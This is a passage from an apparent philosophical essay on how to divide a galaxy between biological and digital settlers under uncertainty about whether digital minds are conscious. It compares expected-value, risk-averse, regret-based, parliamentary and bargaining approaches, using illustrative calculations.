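People can test their own *g* by imagining a gamble that is equally likely to halve or to multiply the number of good lives in a flourishing civilization. At *g* = 0.5, the gamble is worth taking if a win multiplies the number by more than about 1.7. At *g* = 1, a win has to more than double it. At *g* = 2, no win is large enough. That much caution might suit a household managing its income, but it is a strange attitude to other people's lives, so the shares above 90% in the last column are hard to defend.

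### A ceiling on value

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice that might lead someone to think value has an upper limit. One option guarantees a pleasant utopia confined to the Solar System. The other has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value scales linearly, the gamble is vastly better, because a near-best future could spread across 20 billion galaxies.

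Someone who prefers the guarantee may think that one flourishing star system is nearly as good as a galaxy of them. To illustrate this, suppose that *n* star systems full of happy biological people are worth *n*/(*n* + 1/9), which can never exceed 1. For a galaxy of 100 billion stars, this gives:

| Biological star systems | Share of the galaxy | Value if digital minds are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
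| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.9999 |

The first system provides 90% of the insurance that the whole galaxy could. If digital minds are conscious, giving up a thousand systems loses almost no value, because the rest of the galaxy is still worth almost exactly 1.

The best split still gives biological settlers about 97% of the galaxy, because at large populations this curve bends the same way as the *g* = 2 curve. But expanding from 1,000 systems to 97 billion would add only about 0.0001 to the value in the bad case. A planner with any other use for those stars could reasonably stop at a few thousand systems.

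People who stay in the Solar System may already provide most of this insurance. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) uses an estimate that Earth will remain habitable for another billion years. With a steady population of 10 billion, that would mean 10¹⁹ years of human life without settling other stars. If the whole Solar System stayed biological and flourished, it would count as the first system in the table. The value in the bad case would then be 0.9 before any settlers left, and settling one other system would raise it only to about 0.95.

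Biological settlers would then mainly protect against disaster at home. Suppose digital minds are not conscious, and there is a 20% chance that the home population dies out or uploads itself. If its survival is worth 0.9, the expected value without settlers is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One secure colony raises this to about 0.94. That gain is more than four times what the colony would add if home were safe.

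This argument depends on value having a low ceiling. If value is logarithmic, the best share is still 10% even with a biological Solar System, because one system is only a hundred-billionth of the galaxy. However, counting the people at home does correct one flaw in the formula, which treats an empty galaxy as infinitely bad when *g* is 1 or more. A planner using it would accept any sacrifice to avoid the slightest chance of an empty galaxy. If some conscious people are certain to exist elsewhere, the loss is finite.

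### Life elsewhere in the universe

The case for a hedge can disappear if diminishing returns apply to all the value in the universe rather than to the value in one galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part anyone can observe and may be infinite. It therefore probably contains a vast number of alien civilizations. Human descendants could change the total value by only a tiny fraction, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. So a planner who accepts diminishing returns, or even a ceiling, for the universe as a whole should treat value as nearly linear when deciding about one galaxy.

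The amount of life elsewhere need not be enormous to have this effect. At *p* = 0.9, *R* = 10⁴ and *g* = 2, the best biological share is 97% if the rest of the universe is empty, but zero if it contains more good life than about 33 all-biological galaxies would. At *g* = 1, a ninth as much good life as one such galaxy would contain is enough to reduce the best share to zero.

These figures assume that the aliens are conscious whether or not digital minds are. But if ordinary chips cannot support experience, alien civilizations that moved onto computers are not conscious either. Suppose the rest of the universe contains a million galaxies' worth of good biological life, and 10,000 times as much good life if digital minds are conscious. The planner then faces an all-or-nothing choice again. At *g* = 2, everything should go to biological settlers, because good life is scarcer if digital minds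 are not conscious, which is when biological settlers are needed. At *g* = 1, everything should go to digital settlers.

A planner could ignore the aliens by applying diminishing returns only to the difference that the settlement effort makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this view can violate *stochastic dominance*, the principle that Tarsney's argument relies on. Under this principle, nobody should choose a plan if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels.

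Suppose two states of the world, A and B, are equally likely. A cautious plan adds 100 units of good life in either state, while a bold plan adds 210 units in state B and nothing in state A.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Good life elsewhere | 100 | 0 |
| Total with the cautious plan | 200 | 100 |
| Total with the bold plan | 100 | 210 |

The cautious plan gives even chances of 100 and 200, and the bold plan gives even chances of 100 and 210, so the bold plan dominates. But a planner might value only what the plan itself contributes, assigning 0.9 to the first 100 units and at most 1 to any amount. That planner would score the cautious plan at 0.9 and the bold plan at about 0.47, and would therefore choose the cautious plan even though it is dominated.

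This is a problem for the view, but it does not necessarily count against the hedge. In the two-state model, only the mixed fleet is certain to produce some good life, so an all-digital fleet does not dominate it.

As a repair, St Jules (2024) suggests in *Better difference-making views* that the planner list each plan's possible totals from worst to best and compare them in that order. In the example, the cautious plan's 100 and 200 are compared with the bold plan's 100 and 210, so the bold plan wins. But the choice then depends again on beings whom nobody can affect. St Jules also notes that someone might not mind violating stochastic dominance, since a dominated plan can still do better in a particular state of the world.

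Another of St Jules's criticisms is more damaging to the hedge. To measure the difference an option makes, the planner must choose a baseline, and St Jules sees no good reason to privilege any one option as that baseline. Reserving a share for biological people looks cautious compared with an empty galaxy, but risky compared with an all-digital fleet that is ready to launch. In the second case, at *p* = 0.9, the reserve has a 90% chance of preventing about ten thousand good lives for every one it supports. The same aversion to risk can therefore favor or oppose the hedge, depending on the baseline.

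A ceiling on value also counts against settling many systems if some lives are bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views that cap the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things separately. If one good star system gets halfway to the upper limit, one bad system among the 10²² stars within reach can get halfway to the lower limit, which could cancel half the value of an otherwise perfect future. On such a view, each additional colony adds almost no good and some chance of serious harm, so a few carefully run colonies would be better than millions.

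### Giving priority to groups

Some people want humanity to survive alongside digital minds even if those minds are certainly conscious. The best-known theories of what makes a population better do not support this. Suppose one happy human were replaced by ten digital beings, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Total and average well-being would both rise. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, also favors the replacement, because each of the ten new lives adds value.

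A newer view, *group prioritarianism*, gives the extra weight to worse-off groups instead. It adds up the well-being within each group, applies diminishing returns to each group's total, and adds the results. On this view, keeping some humans matters a great deal, no matter how many digital beings flourish.

The best split depends on the curve. If each group's value is the square root of its total well-being, humans should get about 0.1% of resources when *R* is 1,000 and 0.01% when *R* is 10,000. If each group's value is the logarithm of its total well-being, humans should get half. These shares match the *p* = 0.5 row of the earlier table because giving each group its own curve is mathematically like weighting two possible states equally.

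The square-root result matches a compromise in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which gives 99.99% of resources to highly efficient digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a total utilitarian would consider this split 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, the split might be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the civilization so rich. They present the compromise partly as a hedge against moral error.

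Doubts about digital consciousness add little to this case for biological people. With the logarithmic curve, lowering *p* from 1 to 0.9 raises the human share only from 50% to about 53%.

Group prioritarianism also seems to avoid both of Moorhouse and MacAskill's objections. The total well-being of biological humanity stays small however much life exists elsewhere, so additional humans still matter. And because the view ranks whole outcomes rather than one planner's contribution, it does not have to violate stochastic dominance.

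But its recommendations depend on what counts as a group. If emulations of human brains count as part of the human group, the view gives no reason to send anyone with a biological body. If biological humans are a separate group, its defenders have to explain why that difference matters more than, say, having different surnames. One proposed test is whether membership helps explain large gaps in well-being between groups. By that test, humans and highly efficient digital minds are different groups, but biological people and emulations living similar lives might not be.

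Group prioritarianism can also favor a privileged minority. Suppose competition leaves a vast digital population with lives barely worth living, while a few biological people have excellent lives. The digital group might still have far more total well-being. The view could then imply that adding one mediocre life to the biological group is better than doubling the well-being of every digital person.

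The view also has awkward implications for creating new groups. If adding a group could improve the world, a society might improve itself by oppressing some of its members until they counted as a separate group. One way to avoid this is to hold that worlds containing different groups cannot be ranked. We could then use the view to decide how to divide resources once digital minds existed, but not to judge whether a galaxy with both kinds of settler was better or worse than an all-biological one.

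### Choosing without a probability

Some planners may refuse to put any number on *p*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that planners can make reasonable decisions without accepting any one of the theories that fit the available evidence. Scientists often pick the simplest one, but Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. If there is none, a planner should not assume that computers can be conscious just because substrate independence is a simple thesis.

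*Maximin* is a rule for choosing the plan with the best worst case, and it needs no probabilities. In the two-state model, the worst case is always that digital minds are not conscious, and the galaxy is then worth *x*. Maximin therefore gives everything to biological settlers. It would do so even if the lost digital population were a trillion times larger, which makes it hard to accept as a general rule.

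Another rule is *minimax regret*, which chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret. A plan's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best plan for that state. If a plan reserves a share *x*, its regret is *x*(*R* − 1) if digital minds are conscious and 1 − *x* if they are not. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *x* = 1/*R*. At the working value of *R*, this share is 0.01%, or 10 million star systems.

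Manski notes that with two options, maximin picks one of them while minimax regret diversifies, balancing the two possible errors. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) cites Manski's proof that, when either option might be better, the minimax-regret split always includes some of each. It also gives the split's maximum regret as the product of the two largest possible losses divided by their sum. For the settlers, this is (*R* − 1)/*R*, or 0.9999. An all-digital fleet has a maximum regret of 1, so the hedge barely reduces maximum regret.

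The biological share that minimizes the largest possible regret rises from 0.01% to about 50% if regret is measured as a fraction of the best possible value instead of in lives lost. A biological share of *x* loses about a fraction *x* of that value if digital minds are conscious, and 1 − *x* if they are not. The larger of these two losses is smallest when the planner divides the galaxy about equally, which guarantees roughly half of the best possible value in either case. A planner who uses minimax regret must therefore decide which measure of regret to use.

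Other planners might accept a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A very cautious planner could judge each plan by its lowest expected value within the range. If the range for *p* is 20% to 85%, the planner uses 20%, *pR* is 2,000, and everything still goes to digital settlers. The answer changes only if the range extends below 1 in 10,000. Maximin is the extreme case in which the range extends to zero.

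### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A planner can also accept the probabilities but give bad outcomes more weight than those probabilities imply. Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. She can visit one nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. It seems reasonable for her to choose the first, even though the second has a higher average and her pleasure has no diminishing returns.

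The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. The weight, *r*(*p*), depends on the probability *p* of doing at least that well, and for a cautious person it is smaller than *p*. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², Sheila's second reserve scores 0.5² × 100 = 25, below 49.

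For the settlers, the worst outcome is worth *x*, and the improvement if digital minds are conscious is *R*(1 − *x*). Under linear value, a plan's score is therefore:

*x* + *r*(*p*)*R*(1 − *x*)

This is the expected-value formula with *r*(*p*) in place of *p*, so the choice is still all or nothing. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and *R* = 10⁴, only planners with *p* below 1% would send biological settlers. At *p* = 0.5, the weight *r*(*p*) would have to be as small as *p*¹⁴ to change the decision.

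Buchak's theory can favor a mixture when two bets succeed in different circumstances, because combining them evens out the results. But biological settlers provide the same smaller, safer return whether or not digital minds are conscious, so the theory alone does not favor mixing them with digital settlers. Combining the theory with diminishing returns does favor a mixture, with a larger biological share than diminishing returns alone would give. With logarithmic value, *p* = 0.9 and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the biological share rises from 10% to 19%.

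Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should be this cautious on behalf of others. As Mogensen reports, Buchak argues that people making choices for others should be highly risk-avoidant by default, especially if the choices mostly affect future people. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues instead that people choosing between gambles with others' welfare should maximize expected welfare. In simple cases, Snowden's view implies giving to only one charity and, by the same reasoning, sending only one kind of settler.

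Pettigrew thinks the decision should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone it affects, with more weight given to the more risk-averse. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a 2024 reply in *The Monist*, finds little reason for the extra weight and notes that future people's attitudes depend on what the present generation does. Settlement makes this problem worse, because engineers could design digital minds to seek risk or avoid it.

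Strong caution can even count against sending anyone. Pettigrew compares a long happy future, a mediocre one, early extinction and a long miserable future. Efforts to achieve the happy future also make the miserable one somewhat more likely, because they may help humanity survive without ensuring that people live well. Pettigrew therefore argues that a sufficiently risk-averse person should work to hasten extinction, and expects many readers to find this conclusion troubling.

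The two-state model assumes that biological settlers live good lives. If they might be miserable, the worst result of sending them would be worse than an empty galaxy, and a planner following maximin would send nobody. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* argues that even someone strongly averse to risk might do better to reduce future dangers directly than to end humanity early. A cautious planner could apply that reasoning to settlement by starting with a few biological colonies and adding more only if people in them lived well.

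## What a moral parliament or a bargain would allocate

A planner who maximizes expected value or minimizes regret scores every plan by a single standard and picks the best one. Philosophers have also proposed dividing influence over the decision among the views the planner takes seriously. Biological settlers can then get a share of the galaxy even if every view, taken alone, would give all of it either to them or to digital minds.

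The philosophers who devised these methods did not apply them to settlers, so the allocations of stars in this section are new calculations. They use *p* = 0.9, which gives the planner 90% credence in the digital view, on which digital lives count, and 10% in the biological view, on which only biological lives count.

### A parliament of moral theories

In a 2009 blog post, *Moral Uncertainty – Towards a Solution?*, Nick Bostrom suggested that a person who is unsure about morality could imagine a parliament. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom, who was working on the idea with philosopher Toby Ord, called it a metaphor and "a bit under-determined".

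The voting rule matters a great deal. Under simple majority rule, ninety digital delegates could ignore ten biological ones, and every star would go to digital settlers. The planner would do the same by following a favourite theory, meaning the one with the most credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, tentatively prefer *proportional chances voting*, which works as follows:

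1. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree to back a compromise.
2. Each delegate votes for one option.
3. Each option gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so an option with ten votes out of a hundred has a 10% chance.
4. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery with those chances will decide, but in fact the option with the most votes wins.

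The prospect of a lottery gives large parties a reason to bargain with small ones, since even ten votes give an option they hate some chance of winning. The last step keeps that incentive but stops an unpopular option from winning by luck. A planner can stipulate that the imaginary delegates don't notice the trick, though real politicians soon would.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates count only human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also count vertebrates such as pigs, and want the linguine. Ten count all animals, clams included, and want the curry. The remaining twenty follow a rule against eating pork and will accept either of the other dishes. If Kira followed her favourite theory, she would order the pie. In the parliament, sixty delegates strongly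 oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams, but nobody strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win.

The settlers' delegates have no equivalent of the curry, an option both sides find nearly as good as their favorite. Without a deal, the lottery would give a 10% chance of an all-biological galaxy and a 90% chance of an all-digital one. Under linear value, a guaranteed 10% share for biological settlers is worth exactly as much to each side as the lottery, so neither has a reason to accept or refuse it. If they do not accept it, the all-digital plan wins because it has the most votes. But if the delegates are even slightly averse to risk, both sides will prefer a guaranteed share close to 10% for the settlers.

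The result also depends on how the planner divides up the question. Separate lotteries for each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars would give biological settlers about 10 billion stars, typically give or take about 100,000. If each star instead went to the option with the most votes, biological settlers would get none.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament's choices can also go round in a circle. Suppose that three equally large groups of delegates rank three kinds of settler:

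| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ordinary digital | Brain-like hardware | Biological |
| Group 2 | Brain-like hardware | Biological | Ordinary digital |
| Group 3 | Biological | Ordinary digital | Brain-like hardware |

In head-to-head votes, ordinary digital settlers beat brain-like hardware, brain-like hardware beats biological settlers, and biological settlers beat ordinary digital ones. Whoever sets the order of the votes could therefore decide the outcome.

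### Giving each view its own stars

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* replaces the parliament with a market. The planner imagines that each moral theory has an agent, who owns a share of the planner's resources proportional to the planner's credence in that theory. The agents can use their shares as they like, or trade.

Lloyd's main example is a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favors global health charities and 40% in one that favors helping future generations. The two agents have nothing to trade, so the donor gives 60% of the money to global health and 40% to future generations. By the same reasoning, at *p* = 0.9 the biological agent would own 10% of the galaxy and fill it with biological settlers.

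Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop this into Moral Marketplace Theory in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. The proportional split applies if the agents representing the theories reach no agreement, so they make a deal only if both gain from it. Suppose a donor is torn between a theory that favors creating more people and one that opposes creating any. Funding a fertility program and a contraception program equally would achieve nothing, because the two would cancel out. Both agents would rather fund malaria nets, so they agree to spend all the money on those.

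Settlers could make a deal like this if the two sides wanted different things. Suppose the biological side wants only Earth-like planets to live on, and starts with a tenth of the habitable planets and a tenth of the starlight. It could trade the starlight it doesn't need, which is nearly all of it, for the rest of the habitable planets. It would then have ten times as many planets, and the digital side would have nearly all the starlight instead of 90%. The digital side would give up only the planets' matter and the tiny fraction of starlight that falls on them.

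### How a bargain would divide the galaxy

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies a formula from John Nash. For each possible deal, the planner calculates how much each side would gain compared with the *disagreement point*, the outcome if talks fail. The planner then raises each side's gain to the power of the credence in its view, multiplies the results, and chooses the deal with the largest product.

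Suppose that both sides get nothing if talks fail. If biological settlers get a share *x*, the digital side's gain is proportional to 1 − *x* and the biological side's gain is proportional to *x*. The best deal is therefore the one that maximizes:

(1 − *x*)^*p* × *x*^(1 − *p*)

The maximum occurs where *p*/(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)/*x*, so *x* = 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.9, biological settlers get 10%.

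A single planner with logarithmic value would choose the same share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the two sides' gains. The formula therefore introduces diminishing returns even if neither side believes in them.

The efficiency of digital life, *R*, does not affect the bargain. If digital life were a million times more efficient, the product that the bargain maximizes would rise by the same factor for every possible split, so the best share would still be 10%. Kaczmarek and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a theory cannot dominate a person's decisions merely by implying enormous stakes. But *R* also reflects how many people could live, and at *R* = 10⁴ a planner who accepts the bargain gives up about 10% of the expected value of an all-digital galaxy.

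The disagreement point can matter as much as *p*. These are the shares for *p* = 0.9 when both sides value stars linearly:

| What happens if talks fail | Biological share in the deal |
|---|---|
| Neither side gets anything | 10% |
| A lottery gives one side everything, with 90% and 10% chances | 10% |
| Digital settlers take half the galaxy and the rest stays empty | 5% |
| Digital settlers take everything | 0% |
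| Biological settlers take half the galaxy and the rest stays empty | 55% |

A side that would do well without a deal can demand more. Two real groups may be able to predict what would happen if they failed to agree, but nothing settles this for two moral theories in one person's mind. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several disagreement points (the outcomes to assume if there is no deal), including the lottery, doing nothing, and the worst available outcome for each side, but find no decisive reason to prefer one.

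The Nash formula also doesn't account for why someone would want insurance. With linear values, it ranks a guaranteed 10% share for biological settlers and a 10% chance of an all-biological galaxy as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. Someone worried about a galaxy without conscious minds has even more reason to object, because the lottery leaves a 90% chance that every settler is digital.

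Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they concluded that neither approach was clearly better.

### When one side needs very little

A bargain works best when one side can be nearly satisfied while the other gives up little. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes such a compromise, in which humans get only 0.01% of resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with giving everything to humans and giving everything to digital minds, and favor making the compromise more likely and both extremes less likely. Their possible reasons include hedging against moral error, respecting the variety of people's moral views, and political realism. They would also include measures to prevent the mass production of misery,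 which humanity doesn't need in order to thrive.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds that matter morally, not ones that might feel nothing, but their figures can also describe a biological side that needs very little. Suppose a share *x* of the galaxy is worth *x*/(*x* + *k*) to that side. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human point of view, 0.01% may be 90% as good as everything, which would make *k* about 0.000011. The curve is only illustrative, because it rests on one rough judgment that partly reflects wealth created by digital minds.

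With this curve and *p* = 0.9, if neither side gets anything when talks fail, the Nash formula gives biological settlers about 0.1% of the galaxy, or about 110 million star systems, instead of 10%. The biological side gets 99% of the value it could get from the whole galaxy, and the digital side gets 99.9%.

The biological share falls because a side that is almost satisfied gains little by holding out for more. It also becomes much less sensitive to *p*:

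| *p* | Favourite theory | Property rights, or Nash with linear values | Nash with an easily satisfied biological side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | Tie | 50% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 90% | 1% |

Someone who is 10% confident that digital minds are conscious would still give them 99% of the galaxy under the last rule. A planner who finds this kind of bargain fair therefore does not need a precise estimate of *p*.

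Lloyd thinks it is a mistake to give a view a smaller share because it is easier to satisfy. In the charity example, suppose the value of global health donations rises only with their square root, while the value of donations to future generations rises linearly. The Nash formula would then give global health half the money, although the donor has 60% credence in the theory that favors it.

Under property rights, the biological side would start with 10% of the galaxy, however little it needed. But on the curve fitted to Shulman and Bostrom's figure, it would lose only about 0.1% of the value it could get from the whole galaxy if its share fell from 10% to 1%. It would probably trade away the other 9% if the digital side offered something it wanted more, such as protection for people in the Solar System. The two methods may therefore lead to similar allocations, but under property rights the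 biological side would be compensated for the stars it gave up.

### Whether doubts about consciousness deserve delegates

All of these allocations give delegates to the view that only biological lives count. But a moral parliament is supposed to represent moral theories, and doubt about digital consciousness is usually doubt about a fact. Two delegates who both want as many good conscious lives as possible hold the same moral theory, even if they disagree about whether digital minds can be conscious. If they pooled their evidence and settled on *p* = 0.9, both would vote for the plan with the higher expected value, which at *R* = 10⁴ sends only digital settlers.

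The philosophers who developed these methods mostly apply them to moral uncertainty, not to uncertainty about facts. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, each delegate has already allowed for uncertainty about facts when ranking the options. Lloyd stipulates that the donor knows exactly what each donation would achieve, and thinks that dividing resources in proportion to factual probabilities is usually a mistake. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. They seem to divide their money evenly among the funds out of habit, rather than responding sensibly to risk.

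Defenders of the hedge could reply that writers on moral uncertainty often include views that may differ only about facts. Two of Kira's delegations disagree about whether the welfare of clams matters, possibly because they disagree about whether clams feel anything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but devotes her life to them because there are so many. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which has divided its money among "worldviews" that combine moral and factual beliefs. These examples show that moral and factual disagreements are hard to separate in practice, but not that a purely factual doubt deserves its own delegates.

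Lloyd offers a better argument for including views that disagree about *who* counts. Two utilitarians might disagree only about whether animals count. Lloyd denies that they can use the value of a human life as a common unit, because only the one who ignores animals thinks it is always wrong to treat a human badly in order to benefit animals. If there is no common unit, the planner cannot average the two views and has more reason to look for a compromise.

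This argument could justify assigning delegates to people who would give no weight even to conscious digital minds, but not to people who simply believe that digital minds feel nothing. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would send digital settlers if they knew for certain that those settlers were conscious. Anyone who says yes disagrees with the majority only about a fact.

A planner may be unsure both which morality is right and whether digital minds are conscious. Suppose the planner gives 2% credence to a morality on which only biological lives count, and otherwise cares about all conscious lives but is only about 92% sure that digital minds are conscious. The probability that digital lives count is then about 90%. But only two delegates in a hundred would represent the biological view, so a proportional split would give biological settlers 2% of the galaxy rather than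 10%.

Another reply starts from one of Lloyd's own reasons for treating moral and factual uncertainty differently. Luck tends to even out over many bets on a die, but moral mistakes don't, because a theory that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every similar choice. Doubt about whether silicon minds are conscious is like moral doubt in this respect, since settling more stars doesn't spread the risk. This gives a risk-averse planner good reason to be careful, but the planner can account for the danger with diminishing returns, without giving either belief its own delegates.

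### Sharing the stars with people who disagree

The case for a bargain is stronger when the two sides are real people. A planner can combine conflicting evidence into a single probability, but people who have argued for years about consciousness may never agree on one. Imagine two civilizations in which the average confidence that digital minds are conscious is 90%:

- In the first, everyone is 90% confident. If they all accept linear value and expected-value reasoning, they will agree to send only digital settlers.
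- In the second, nine-tenths of the people are certain that digital minds are conscious, and one-tenth are certain that they are not. If everyone has an equal claim to the stars, the doubters can claim a tenth of them.

In the second civilization, the biological share depends on how many people doubt digital consciousness, not on how likely they are to be right. If 30% of the population doubted it, the biological share would be 30%, even if a well-informed outsider put *p* at 0.99. The majority might think this wasteful and still accept it as a fair condition of living together.

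*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that groups with different values can expect to do better by striking a deal than by fighting for everything. Suppose the doubters have a 10% chance of winning a fight for the galaxy and are as easily satisfied as the biological side in the fitted example. They would prefer a guaranteed share as small as about 0.0001% of the galaxy, or some 120,000 star systems, to the fight. If the majority has linear values, it would give up as much as 10% to avoid the fight. Both sides would therefore prefer any deal between those two shares to a fight.

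The second civilization could also use its members' differences in belief to make a deal. The majority could promise to hand over some of its stars if anyone ever proves that digital minds are not conscious, and in return the doubters could accept fewer stars at the start. The majority would expect never to have to keep the promise, and if it did, it would give up stars where nobody had been living a good life. Lloyd describes similar contracts between imagined agents, in which one side gives something up now in exchange for a promise about a future event. But the promise would be worth little to the doubters unless they expected a convincing test of consciousness and trusted the majority's descendants to honor it.

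Kaczmarek and colleagues credit Ord with the term *moral trade* for deals between people with different moral views. In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is for some people to reach the right moral view, or care about doing good, and then to trade or compromise with everyone else. In the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill defines a mostly-great future as one at least half as valuable as a best feasible future, which is roughly the best that humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well.

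A 10% biological share, measured against the best division of the same galaxy, would easily pass that test if digital minds are conscious, since 90% of the possible digital lives would still exist. If digital minds are not conscious and value is proportional to the amount of biological settlement, the galaxy would have only a tenth of its possible value and would fail. The 10% share would pass in both cases if the value of biological settlement rose as quickly as in the example fitted to Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

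Some real disagreements might suit this sort of trade. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, that a great future must have recognizably human values, with a "worthy successor" view, that it must be radically different from humanity today. Supporters of the first might be content with a modest number of well-protected biological settlements, while supporters of the second might care mostly about what happens everywhere else.

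Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats and extortion could cancel the gains from compromise or even leave the world worse off. For example, a group that wanted more stars could threaten to create large numbers of suffering minds unless the others gave way. If such threats worked, the groups that cared most about preventing suffering would be the easiest to exploit.

Bargains also tend to favor the powerful. Shulman and Bostrom worry that dividing resources by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". A small community of doubters without ships or allies could expect very little, however good its arguments. To protect it, the civilization would have to give everyone a fair starting claim before negotiations began, as the property-rights approach does.

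The civilization would have to decide whether its digital citizens have claims too. Excluding them would be a serious injustice if they are conscious, but if they are not, and welfare requires consciousness, including them would give most of the stars to beings with no welfare. Digital citizens could also multiply their claims by copying themselves. To stop people from winning elections this way, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share their voting power with them. If claims to the stars worked the same way, a digital population that grew ten-thousandfold by copying would have the same total claim as before, and the doubters would keep their share.

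## Waiting, learning and carrying biology in storage

The calculations so far assume that planners choose the biological share before anyone leaves. But evidence about digital consciousness may improve, so planners might do better to keep the choice open. They could delay all settlement until researchers understand consciousness. They could send digital settlers now, with stored genomes and the means to grow people, and switch to biological settlement if research suggests that digital minds are not conscious. Or they could send living biological settlers at once.

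| | What it costs now | What planners can undo later | Who decides later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back settlement | Starlight and distant galaxies that slip away during the delay | Everything except the lost time | Governments at home |
| Settle digitally and carry genomes | A few grams of cargo per probe | How each star is used, but not the energy already spent | The digital settlers, unless someone can overrule them |
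| Send living settlers at once | The digital lives their share could have supported | The share itself, if the settlers upload or give it up | The settlers' descendants |

Unlike living settlers, waiting and storage help only if someone finds out whether digital minds are conscious.

### What an answer would be worth

Take a planner with linear value, *p* = 0.9 and *R* = 10⁴, who would send only digital settlers if forced to choose today. That plan has an expected value of *pR* = 9,000, where an all-biological galaxy is worth 1. Suppose that research has a probability *q* of settling the question. The value of waiting for it, in a calculation that does not come from any published source, works out as follows:

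1. If researchers show that digital minds are conscious, the planner sends digital settlers. That was the plan anyway, so the answer gains nothing.
2. If they show that digital minds are not conscious, the planner switches to biological settlers and gets a galaxy worth 1 instead of 0. This happens with probability *q*(1 − *p*).
3. If they settle nothing, the planner sends digital settlers as before.

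The expected gain is therefore *q*(1 − *p*), or 0.05 if *q* is 0.5. If the delay wastes a fraction *d* of the galaxy's resources, the expected loss is about *d* × *pR*, or 9,000*d*. Waiting is worthwhile only if *d* is below 0.05/9,000, or about 5.6 in a million.

Even that small fraction allows a long wait. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated that the region people could ever affect loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year as the universe expands. At that rate, a delay breaks even at about 28,000 years. For a single galaxy, the loss is time in which it could have been settled. If a civilization there would otherwise last for Newberry's 2.5 billion years, the break-even delay is about 14,000 years.

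In absolute terms, Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10²⁹ potential digital lives, or more than 10¹³ if everyone has to be biological. He still concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

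Given a 10% chance of a galaxy without experience, research with an even chance of catching the mistake would justify waiting about 5,000 years. The research removes five percentage points of risk, which at Bostrom's rate would justify waiting 50 million years. But that rate assumes that avoiding the catastrophe saves the whole future. If digital minds feel nothing, finding out saves only a biological galaxy, worth a ten-thousandth of what the planner had hoped for, so the justified delay shrinks by the same factor.

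An answer would be worth far more if engineers could also use it to build conscious machines. Suppose that in half the cases where ordinary chips can't support consciousness, brain-like hardware could, and would support 5,000 times as much good life as biology. A negative answer would then save about 2,500 times as much value on average. The break-even value of *d* would rise to about 1.4%, which by Ord's figures is a delay of roughly 70 million years. A planner with linear value therefore has much more reason to find out which machines are conscious than to prepare biology as a fallback.

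### Carrying the option along

Carrying human genomes in storage can provide the same gain as waiting, without the delay. Digital settlers leave on time, and if they are conscious, nothing is lost. If research later shows that they are not, machines at each star grow people from the genomes. The gain is *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of the galaxy's resources that the digital settlers have used before the switch.

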